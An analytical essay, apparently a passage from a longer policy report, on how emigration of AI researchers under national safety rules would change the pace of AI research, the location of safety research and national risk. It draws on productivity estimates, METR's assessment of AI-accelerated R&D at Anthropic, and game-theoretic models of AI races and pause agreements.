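AI research needs chips as well as people. If a tenth of a company's researchers leave, those who remain have more chips each, so the work should slow by less than a tenth. A common simplification is that, with computing power fixed, the pace of progress is proportional to *N*^*a*, where *N* is the number of researchers and *a* is between 0 and 1.

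| Researchers lost | Slowdown if *a* = 0.3 | Slowdown if *a* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 7.6% (the example above) | 2.3% | 5.4% |
| 10% | 3.1% | 7.1% |
| 50% | 19% | 38% |

One way to estimate *a* is from the share of a company's research budget that goes to salaries. That share roughly shows how much its research effort depends on people, because a company that wants the most research for its money will hire until another dollar of salary adds as much as another dollar of chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of training models, which would put *a* near 0.3. But that estimate dates from 2024, and companies may misjudge what their researchers are worth. Progress may also respond less than proportionally to effort, for instance because teams duplicate each other's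 work.

Another approach is to look at how companies respond when prices change. For *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) collected data on staff, wages and computing power at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers over that period. If companies responded by using far more of it per researcher, the two can probably substitute for each other.

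Whether computing power can make up for lost researchers depends on how it is measured. Using the raw amount, Whitfill and Wu estimated an elasticity of substitution of 2.58. Companies raised computing power per researcher by about 2.6 percent for each 1 percent rise in wages relative to the price of computing, so chips could make up for many lost researchers. But larger models also need larger experiments. When Whitfill and Wu accounted for this by counting how many near-frontier experiments a company could run, the estimate was −0.10. Negative values are impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that researchers and experiments can't replace each other at all.

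In that case no single value of *a* would work. Suppose each experiment needs one researcher and a company has enough chips for 100 experiments. If it has 110 researchers, it can lose ten without slowing down. If it has 100, losing ten reduces its experiments by a tenth. More chips couldn't make up for the lost researchers, and researchers who moved somewhere without chips would add nothing there.

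Neither estimate deserves much weight. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, and they assumed that every company's research computing was always a third of its training computing. A constant error in that ratio would matter little, but if the ratio changed over time, the second estimate could be badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive and suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice as many researchers and the same chips. An answer of 23 percent would imply that *a* is 0.3, and 62 percent would imply 0.7.

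A researcher's contribution also depends on the number of chips at the destination. If *a* is 0.3 and a country has half as many chips per researcher as home, an extra researcher there adds about 62 percent as much as she did before, close to the figure in the example. The loss could be far larger in China. Alexander puts the American lead in computing power at tenfold, and Carnegie counts more researchers in China than in America, so an average newcomer to China would add less than a fifth as much as before. A chief scientist with priority access to a company's chips would lose much less.

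A single wave of departures may matter less than a lasting fall in recruitment. Staff numbers at frontier companies grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025, according to an Epoch AI estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues. If the research workforce in the example doubled each year, it would make up its 7.6 percent loss in about six weeks. This assumes that the new staff are as good as those who left and that the rule doesn't discourage them from coming. The second assumption is weaker, because visa policy seems to have affected newcomers more than settled researchers.

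### As AI does more of the research

All these figures rest on the assumption that people do the research. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, "leads" means that the AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a human supervises. AI at least collaborates in more than 90 percent of the work, but Anthropic found no area where it works fully autonomously.

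Anthropic based the 26% figure on internal records, including Slack messages. It acknowledges that the industry has no standard method for measuring this and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work is risky, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. The exact share may mean little, but the rise since February is more informative if the company rated both months the same way.

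Staff at METR, the nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, concluded in November that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The benchmark estimate behind this conclusion falls from 1.9 to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration.

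Anthropic staff who use its best unreleased model told METR they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR is confident that faster growth in training computing did not cause the acceleration in model improvement. If the 12-fold gain is real and explains why the models are improving twice as fast, *a* is about 0.28. If staff exaggerate and the true gain is threefold, *a* is 0.63. The self-reports came from interviews and informal polls, so they can't settle which value is right.

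On one of two opposing views, automation makes the migration of a few experts matter more. Anthropic has sketched a future in which a company of 100 people does the work of 10,000 or even 100,000, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. Suppose a research project has ten equal steps with 100 people working on each, and AI learns to do eight of the steps almost instantly. If all 1,000 people share the two remaining steps, the project runs five times as fast, and each person who leaves takes away five times as much work as before.

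On the other view, the location of chips matters more than the location of human researchers, because AI systems that do research run on chips. In the most extreme of Anthropic's scenarios, AI systems improve themselves and only computing power limits the pace. In August, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing used by internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. A company could move work like this to a foreign data centre without asking anyone to emigrate, if its government let it send the model there.

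Both views could be right at different times. The model in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) treats research tasks as complements, so the tasks that only humans can do slow down the rest. As AI improves, fewer of these tasks remain, and the people who do them become more important. Once AI can do those tasks too, their departure hardly matters. The model leaves out a possible shortage of chips for experiments, which could slow research first.

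For now the experts seem to matter more. People still supervise the work at Anthropic, and human review of code has become the bottleneck, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that for AI progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips, each extra point on a standard capability index would have to raise research productivity by at least 15 percent. They roughly put recent models at 9 percent, though rising. This could change quickly. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation that Claude will lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and plausibly automate nearly all of it by the end of that year. Todd extended a trend in Anthropic's own ratings, so the dates are highly uncertain.

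An expert who leaves can't take her employer's best model with her. A few months before the METR report, Anthropic staff using Mythos 5 reported about half the productivity gain that they now report from its successor. An expert who moved to a laboratory with a model as good as Mythos 5 might therefore be half as productive as before, and one who moved to a laboratory with no useful AI might be a twelfth as productive. If 40 of 100 displaced researchers resumed the work, leakage would be 20 percent in the first case and 3 percent in the second. The productivity gap would narrow as foreign models caught up. Until then, automation adds more to what a laboratory loses when an expert leaves than to what her new laboratory gains.

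### The size and location of safety research

Safety research is a much smaller field than capability research, so a few researchers moving can change it more. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimates that about 600 full-time equivalents were doing technical AI safety research in 2025 and another 500 were doing non-technical work such as policy, up from about 300 and 100 in 2022. The count is based on a list of known organisations that its compiler acknowledged was incomplete. It may also miss people who do safety research as part of another job.

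The technical safety field grew by about 26 percent a year over those three years, while frontier companies at least doubled their total staff each year from 2023 to 2025. Safety researchers have therefore become a smaller share of the AI workforce, unless the count missed a great many of them.

Employers' locations give only a rough idea of where technical safety researchers live. Many of the best-known employers are in the San Francisco Bay Area (including Anthropic, OpenAI and METR) or London (including Google DeepMind and the AI Security Institute). The institute's roughly 90 technical staff in August 2025 equalled 15 percent of the estimated world total of technical safety researchers. A rule or grant programme that moved 60 of these researchers to another country would move about a tenth of the field.

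Losing people probably slows safety research more than capability research. During one week in July 2026, about 6 percent of Anthropic's computing power for AI research and development went to safety, according to Mint. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports the company's warning that this share is an imperfect measure of its effort, because safety research can take a lot of time without needing as much computing power as training. That suggests *a* is higher for safety research. If *a* were 0.7 for safety research and 0.3 for capability research, a rule that drove away a tenth of each group would slow safety research by 7 percent and capability research by 3 percent, so capability research would pull further ahead even though the mix of researchers stayed the same.

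### Access to frontier models

Safety researchers need access to models as well as colleagues. Some can work anywhere because they study theory or models that anyone can download. Others need to examine a frontier company's newest systems, which may have dangerous abilities that older models lack. The fastest progress at Anthropic is visible only in models it hasn't released, so an outsider testing only public models would have missed much of the acceleration that METR found.

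For its assessment, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic for 11 weeks. They conducted about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power and AI use. METR is based in Berkeley, a short trip from Anthropic's headquarters. A team abroad could have done some of this work remotely, but Anthropic would have had to send some of its most sensitive data overseas, and export controls like those of June 2026 could have blocked the team's access entirely.

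Researchers at an AI company have the best access to its models and can change them before release. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, says most AI research happens inside frontier laboratories, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge the rate of progress (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). But a company can decide what its employees publish and which problems they work on. Some of their safety work may also make its products more capable.

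Government researchers aren't paid by the AI companies they study, and in some countries the law lets their colleagues demand information from those companies. They can also combine what they learn about a model with secret intelligence about who might misuse it. However, they earn less than company researchers and, in Britain at least, know little about how companies train their best models.

Independent researchers can disagree with a company in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. An Anthropic employee who reached the same conclusion might not have been able to publish it.

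This independence has limits when the company owns the data. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. McCandlish accepts that this makes the work harder to check, but he defends the redactions as commercially necessary and says that publishing the causes of the speedup would help others go faster too. That concern is reasonable, but the redactions prevent other safety researchers from building on much of what METR learned.

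Anthropic also plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access comparable to its employees', as Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. The evaluators would keep some of an outsider's freedom, but with that much access they may have to work in Anthropic's offices, which would tie independent safety research more closely to the company's location.

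These arguments favour having some safety researchers in all three places. A country that moved most of its specialists from companies into a public institute would gain public knowledge but lose people who can fix a model during training. If a restrictive rule drove companies away, the institute might lose access to their models even if it kept its staff.

### When migration speeds research, slows it or splits it

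A pause stops the use of chips as well as the work of people, so its effect differs from that of ordinary emigration. Take a country with half of the world's frontier researchers and 70 percent of the chips, and suppose it bans all frontier research. Assume that progress varies as researchers^*a* × chips^(1 − *a*), and that the idle chips stay in the country. The table gives the pace of world research afterwards, as a percentage of its pace before the ban:

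| Home researchers who resume the work abroad | *a* = 0.3 | *a* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35% | 43% |
| 40% | 39% | 54% |
| All | 43% | 70% |

If *a* is 0.3, world research would run at less than half its old pace even if every researcher emigrated, because they would all have to share the 30 percent of chips that were already abroad. If *a* is 0.7, emigration would undo nearly half of the slowdown. If companies could also move the idle chips abroad and every researcher followed, research would return to its old pace. Whether a pause slows research may therefore depend more on chip exports than on where researchers go.

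The model is crude because it treats the world as one laboratory and does not account for foreign governments building more data centres in response, which would weaken the slowdown over time. According to The Next Web, Anthropic has warned that a pause by one laboratory alone would only change who leads. The same could be true of a national pause, even if world research slowed a great deal.

Migration would speed up capability research mainly if researchers moved somewhere with plenty of chips and few experts. If *a* is 0.3, a destination with 50 percent more chips per researcher would make newcomers a third more productive. Leakage would then exceed 100 percent if more than about three-quarters of the displaced researchers resumed capability research. A Gulf state with large new data centres fits this description better than China does. For this to happen, the home country's rules would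 have to be strict enough to make researchers leave while still allowing chip exports, unless the destination had its own supply of chips.

Migration caused by light rules is unlikely to change the pace of research much in either direction. If a disclosure law drove away 1 percent of researchers and none of them ever worked on AI again, capability research would slow by 0.3 to 0.7 percent. The time that the remaining researchers spent on compliance could easily slow it more.

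Migration could separate safety researchers from the systems they study. Under a pause that exempts safety experiments, most of those who left would probably be people who train models. The testers who stayed would still have the last models trained before the pause, but those would quickly become outdated. If METR is right that Anthropic made as much progress in the past year as it used to make in about two, a one-year-old model is now about as outdated as a two-year-old model used to be.

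Public money could also separate safety researchers from frontier companies by attracting them to a country that has none. They would have secure jobs and good colleagues, but would depend on foreign companies for models and on foreign governments for permission to use them. The UK avoids some of this dependence because DeepMind is in London, and the EU has tried to address it with a legal right of access to models.

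If a whole company moved abroad, its safety and capability researchers would stay together. Its safety team could still study every new model, but independent evaluators and the home government's testers might lose their access.

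## What migration would do to national risk

A country can still be harmed by a company's models after its government's testers lose access to them. Nobody has measured how migration under an AI safety rule would change that risk. The arithmetic here uses invented numbers, and the economists and political scientists who model technology races also chose most of their inputs rather than measuring them. Their work can still show what would have to be true for a safety rule to backfire.

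### Counting the risk

In the earlier example, a country has 1,000 frontier researchers, a rule ends the frontier work of 100 of them, and the leakage rate is 24 percent. If one researcher's output at home is one unit, the country loses 100 units of research, and 24 units reappear abroad.

Suppose each unit of home research carries one unit of risk for the country. Losing 100 units then removes 100 units of risk. If the rule also makes the remaining 900 units 5 percent safer, it removes another 45, so the risk from home research falls by 145.

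The research abroad adds 24*f* units of risk to the home country, where *f* is how dangerous a unit of foreign work is to that country relative to a unit of home work. If *f* is 1, the country is 121 units safer on balance. Its risk rises only if *f* exceeds 145 ÷ 24, or about 6.

Carelessness alone is unlikely to raise *f* to 6. If foreign laboratories caused three times as much accidental harm per unit of research as domestic ones, and 80 percent of that harm reached the home country, *f* would be 2.4. For *f* to reach 6, the home country would also have to expect the host government to use the technology against it, and expect more harm from that than from accidents.

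The rule looks worse once relative position counts. The gap between home and foreign research narrows by 124 units, 100 because the home country does less and 24 because other countries do more. If each unit of lost lead costs the country *c*, the total change in risk is

−145 + 24*f* + 124*c*.

When *f* is 1, the rule's net effect on national risk changes sign at a *c* of about 0.98. The rule then makes the country worse off if losing a unit of lead raises its risk about as much as a unit of its own research does.

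At this leakage rate, the case against the rule rests mostly on the race. The country would lose 100 of the 124 units even if all the displaced researchers left AI research, and the net effect would then change sign at a *c* of 1.45 instead of 0.98. Migration therefore changes the conclusion only for someone whose estimate of *c* lies between those values. Someone who puts it at 2 would oppose the rule even if nobody could emigrate, and someone who puts it at 0.3 would support it despite emigration.

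That changes if researchers move somewhere they can get more done:

| Leakage rate | *f* above which risk rises, if *c* is 0 | *c* above which risk rises, if *f* is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 1.45 |
| 24% | 6.0 | 0.98 |
| 36% | 4.0 | 0.80 |
| 104% | 1.4 | 0.20 |

In the last row, migration does most of the damage, and the brain-drain argument is strong.

People who agree about their rivals can also disagree about *c*, because *c* compares the harm of losing a unit of lead with the danger of a unit of home research. Someone who thinks home research is nearly harmless will give *c* a very high value, whatever they think of China.

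### What adding up units hides

The sum treats every unit alike, but losing 124 units matters far less to a country with a lead of 1,000 than to one with a lead of 150, which would be left almost level. Danger may also rise in jumps rather than steadily. If the main risk is that somebody builds a particular system, 24 units of foreign research could matter enormously or hardly at all, depending on whether they determine who builds it first.

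The sum also leaves out time. Slower research gives safety researchers longer to prepare for each new level of capability, but it also keeps the world at the current level for longer.

The most important omission may be that foreign laboratories learn from the leader. If a 100-unit fall in research at home left them with fewer results to copy, their progress would slow. If they lost 24 units of research as a result, migration would have no net effect on foreign research.

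### What determines *f* and *c*

In *Cruxes on US lead for some domestic AI regulation*, a forum post, Zach Stein-Perlman lists the questions that decide how much American rules would slow American AI relative to everybody else's, and how bad that would be. He attaches no numbers, but most of his questions bear on *f* or *c*:

| Question | Bears on | His impression |
|---|---|---|
| How much safer are leading American laboratories than Chinese ones? | *f* | A lot |
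| Would China follow American rules voluntarily? | *f* | Very unlikely |
| How far behind is China, and how well can the US and its allies deny it chips? | *c* | None given |
| How much worse is it for China to control powerful AI? | *c* | Moderately, but less important than safety |
| Would the US drop its rule because it was losing its lead? | Both | Depends on the rule |

He mentioned denying China talent only in a footnote, as less important than denying it chips. He asked readers for the answers to two questions he thought particularly important: whether American rules could reach companies abroad, and whether a laboratory could move to escape them. Redwood Research's essay partly answers the second, at least for whole companies.

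The selection effect also affects *f*. If the least careful researchers leave, foreign work becomes more dangerous, but the home country also loses more than 100 units of risk, because those researchers were its most dangerous.

The evidence on *c* has changed. When ChatGPT was new, the newsletter Navigating AI Risks argued that the American lead was large enough to leave time for guardrails, partly because export controls would keep the best chips from China. Abiri reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems later shrank from 9 to 2 percent in 13 months. The US has also loosened its chip controls. According to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a January 2026 rule has the US review exports of H200-class chips to China case by case instead of presuming it will refuse them.

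Abiri concludes that a lead which disappears within months isn't worth sacrificing safety for, which in effect means that *c* is low. That holds if the lead would have disappeared anyway. But if the harm comes from being overtaken, losing one more unit of lead is worse for a country with a small lead than for a country with a large one. A gap in test scores is also weak evidence of how many months it would take to close.

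Stein-Perlman guesses that the US should avoid slowing its leading laboratories much. He would prefer that it require incident reports, clarify liability, and slow foreign progress through export controls, better security and limits on publishing research. He says he would reconsider if foreign laboratories were further behind than he believed, or American ones less safe. In the formula, the first would probably lower *c* and the second would lower *f*.

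### How a follower responds to a slower leader

Much of the formal work starts from a 2016 model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, which *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) summarises. In the model, each competitor chooses how safe to be, being safer slows a competitor down, and the fastest wins. Cutting safety improves a competitor's chances but gives the others a reason to do the same.

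*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) later modeled when this happens. In the model, two states learn about a dangerous technology over time and decide when to use it. A laggard waits if it is far behind or only moderately hostile to the leader. A more hostile laggard that is close enough to have a chance cuts corners on safety, because it can't win any other way. The paper compares this laggard to a runner who is slightly behind near the end of a race and could win only by cheating.

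The same 24 units could therefore raise or lower the risk of disaster, depending on how far behind the receiving country is. They could bring a hostile country that had given up back within reach, which would raise the risk. They could also draw a country already close behind level, which would lower the risk because it would no longer need to gamble, though the home country would still have lost its lead. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives some experimental support to the idea that countries gamble when they are behind. Participants who were behind were more inclined to choose unsafe development, but they were playing a simplified game, so this is weak evidence about governments.

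Emigrants also bring information about how far ahead their old employers are. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) find that states compete less when they learn they are far apart in the race, but drastically reduce safety when they learn they are close.

### Whether the leader would stay slow

The preprint *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that choose between pausing and racing towards superintelligence, with a 15 percent risk of catastrophe if the winner raced. In one possible outcome, called Subversion, the leader pauses while the laggard races. The leader accepts this because it will probably win anyway.

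Migration could end that arrangement. This follows from their equations for a winner-takes-all contest with little technological uncertainty, if losing control of AI is twice as bad as a safe win is good. A leader with an 88 percent chance of winning if both sides raced then does better to pause, even though the laggard races. If its chance falls to 73 percent, it does better to race. The leader might therefore repeal a pause that let enough researchers leave, which is one of Stein-Perlman's worries. In the model, however, each state chooses only once, and the race stops when somebody wins.

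Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two competitors that can change speed at any time. The competitors are companies, though Fudenberg and Koh think the results might apply to the United States and China. In what they call pacing, the follower races until it catches up with the leader. The leader goes a chosen distance beyond what current safety knowledge can handle, then waits for either safety knowledge or its rival to catch up. Once the two competitors are level, both hold back unless they are already too far beyond what safety knowledge can handle.

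Pacing can last only if the danger is high enough. When the danger is low, both sides race, and at levels in between, either outcome is possible. Faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain, and hidden capabilities make it harder. If the danger is high and both sides recognise it, a leader loses less by letting a rival catch up, because the rival then has its own reason to stop.

### When the leader slows down

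*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) comes closest to modelling a safety rule in a country with a rival. In the model, the follower starts six months behind and gets 81 percent of its initial progress from the leader's discoveries. If the leader stops, those discoveries run out, so the follower needs 12 months to catch up instead of six.

A leader that uses those 12 months for safety research cuts the probability of a global catastrophe from 80 percent to 29 percent. If the leader and follower paused together, it would fall only slightly further, to 27 percent. Capping the monthly risk lowers the probability of a catastrophe from the leader's own systems from 75 percent to 65 percent, but with the follower racing, it raises the global probability from 80 percent to 97 percent. Making researchers use older models lowers the leader's probability to 68 percent but raises the global one to 87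 percent. Both rules slow the leader late, when AI is already very capable, and so let a less careful follower catch up at the most dangerous point.

The point about timing is more useful than these percentages, which describe a scenario and aren't estimates. The percentages also depend on the assumption that the first country to finish ends the danger for everyone. If both countries pause for two years, the probability of catastrophe is 7 percent with that assumption and 79 percent without it.

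Gan doesn't model emigration, but the equations can be used to estimate its effect. Emigrants who raised the follower's own research by 10 percent would shorten its catch-up time by about half a month. They would have a larger effect if they turned a country that mostly copies into one that invents. If the follower kept the same initial speed but got only 41 percent of its progress from the leader, it would catch up in 7.6 months instead of 12, because its progress would no longer dwindle when the leader stopped. Heninger's distinction between inventing a technology and copying it therefore matters to risk as well as to clusters.

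### An ally or a rival

Stein-Perlman uses "China" to mean any foreign state, even Canada. This is convenient for listing questions, but it hides large differences between those states. Stafford and colleagues think Britain would be unlikely to sacrifice safety for speed to catch up with an American weapon, while Russia might.

Suppose the leader cares about the gap between its alliance and a rival. Researchers who go to an ally then keep working on the same side, so their 24 units reduce the loss from 100 to 76. If they go to the rival, the loss is 124. With an *f* of 1 for the ally and 3 for the rival, the results are:

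| Where the emigrants go | Change in risk | *c* above which risk rises |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere; they leave the field | −145 + 100*c* | 1.45 |
| An ally | −121 + 76*c* | 1.59 |
| A rival | −73 + 124*c* | 0.59 |

Someone who puts *c* above 1 should prefer researchers to move to an ally rather than give up AI, because in their view the researchers' help in the race outweighs the danger of their work, whereas someone who mainly fears accidents should prefer them to quit. Both would need a count of emigrants that records their destinations.

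Researchers who move to an allied country can still increase national risk. Rivals can steal from the ally's laboratories or hire from them, and an emigrant who starts a company adds another competitor. In Gan's companion paper, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), the probability of catastrophe is 53 percent with two racing laboratories, 75 percent with three and 81 percent with four. Forty emigrants who joined an existing company might therefore add less risk than four who founded a new one.

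### Three countries

**A leader with a cluster.** The main example roughly describes the United States. Much of the danger it faces comes from its own laboratories, so its rules can reduce a large share of that danger. Network effects and its power over chips also limit leakage. But it has the most lead to lose, so *c* will usually decide whether a restrictive rule is worthwhile. The decision is easier for disclosure rules, because they displace few researchers and even a small improvement in safety applies to nearly all of the country's research.

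Britain is the obvious example of a middle power with a strong safety institute. Suppose such a country has 50 of the world's 1,000 units, and a restrictive rule displaces 10. Eight of those researchers join the leader's cluster, where each gets 10 percent more done, so they add 8.8 units there. If the rule makes the remaining 40 units 5 percent safer, home risk falls by 12 units. With *f* at 1, the net gain is only 3.2 units.

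The country still faces 950 units of work done elsewhere. If its institute's tests made that work 1 percent safer, its risk would fall by 9.5 units, about three times the reduction from the rule. For such a country, access to foreign models matters more than the number of researchers at home, so it should be wary of any rule that would make companies stop sharing their models. Foreign governments and companies also have more reason to listen to a country that builds frontier AI, so losing its own leading company could reduce its influence, which the calculation leaves out.

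A country with no frontier research has almost no researchers to lose. It still bears the risk from other countries' work, so it benefits when a leading country restrains itself. In the main example, with *f* at 1, that restraint would lower its risk by 121 units, even if it passed no law of its own.

The country might still be tempted to host the displaced researchers. It would keep the jobs and taxes, while any accident that spread across borders would harm it almost as much if the researchers had gone elsewhere. Refusing them would make the country safer only if other possible hosts refused too. This supports the critics' premise that some government will welcome the researchers. The country could do more for itself by protecting its hospitals, banks and power grid, which would lower *f* for every laboratory in the world.

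### Designs that change the result

**Shared rules among allies** help the middle power most. Its researchers left mainly for the leader's cluster, so they would have much less reason to go if the leader adopted the same rule. If nobody resumed the work abroad, the net gain would rise from 3.2 units to 12, not counting the safer work in the leader's own laboratories. The leader gains less from stopping emigration to allies, because that emigration did it little harm, but a shared rule also prevents a whole company from moving to an ally to avoid the law.

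Some countries might agree on a common rule. Navigating AI Risks points out that Britain, Japan and Israel work closely with the United States, while China is more isolated. A reader of Stein-Perlman's post thought Canada was fairly likely to follow an American rule that seemed well founded. In Gan's model of three laboratories, a common rule lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 6 percent, and restraint by one laboratory lowers it much less. The model has no foreign rivals, so it overstates what an alliance without China could achieve.

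**Rules tied to market access** still apply to a company's products if the company moves abroad. For the leader in the main example, making the 24 foreign units 5 percent safer would remove only 1.2 units of risk, so the rule would help mainly by giving companies less reason to leave. A middle power would gain much more from the rule's direct effect. If half of the 950 foreign units went into products for its market and the rule made them 5 percent safer, its risk would fall by nearly 24 units. Since companies can give up a small market, Britain would probably need to act with the EU or the United States to have that much influence.

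**Safety funding paired with a restriction** gives displaced researchers other work. In the main example, 60 of the 100 neither emigrated nor continued frontier research. If the government hired some of them and their work made the remaining 900 units another 3 percent safer, risk would fall by 27 units, more than the 24 that migration added at an *f* of 1. Some of the 40 emigrants might also stay for those jobs.

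Funding alone may achieve less than it appears to, because people take more risks with a technology they think is safer. Stafford and colleagues find that safety improvements can increase total risk when the technology is still very unsafe. In Gan's laboratory model, raising the share of computing spent on safety from 5 to 25 percent leads companies to put more into capability research too. The probability of catastrophe still falls from 75 to about 54 percent, but a limit on capability research would stop companies from offsetting part of this reduction. Governments needn't pay for all the safety research themselves. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) proposes a voluntary fund, financed from the profits of the AGI race, to speed it up.

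**Controls on copying** protect the lead without slowing research at home. In Gan's model, halving the rate at which the follower absorbs the leader's discoveries gives the leader almost three more months. If the leader uses them to extend its pause, the probability of catastrophe falls by 11 percentage points. But Stein-Perlman's limits on publication could make researchers leave, since many want others to read their work.

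**An agreement with the rival** would address the race directly. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. In Gan's version, both countries pause and monitor each other. Their stock of chips keeps growing, so the later a country cheated, the faster it would catch up, and the more monitoring each side would need to deter it. In the main scenario, the agreement lasts about 19 months before monitoring becomes too expensive. It can last about 25 months if the two countries also match their safety research.

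Earlier migration to the rival would shorten that period. If the follower got only 41 percent of its progress from the leader, the agreement could last two and a half months. A leader that hopes to negotiate a pause therefore has a reason to keep its most inventive researchers from leaving before talks begin, even if losing them would do little harm by itself.
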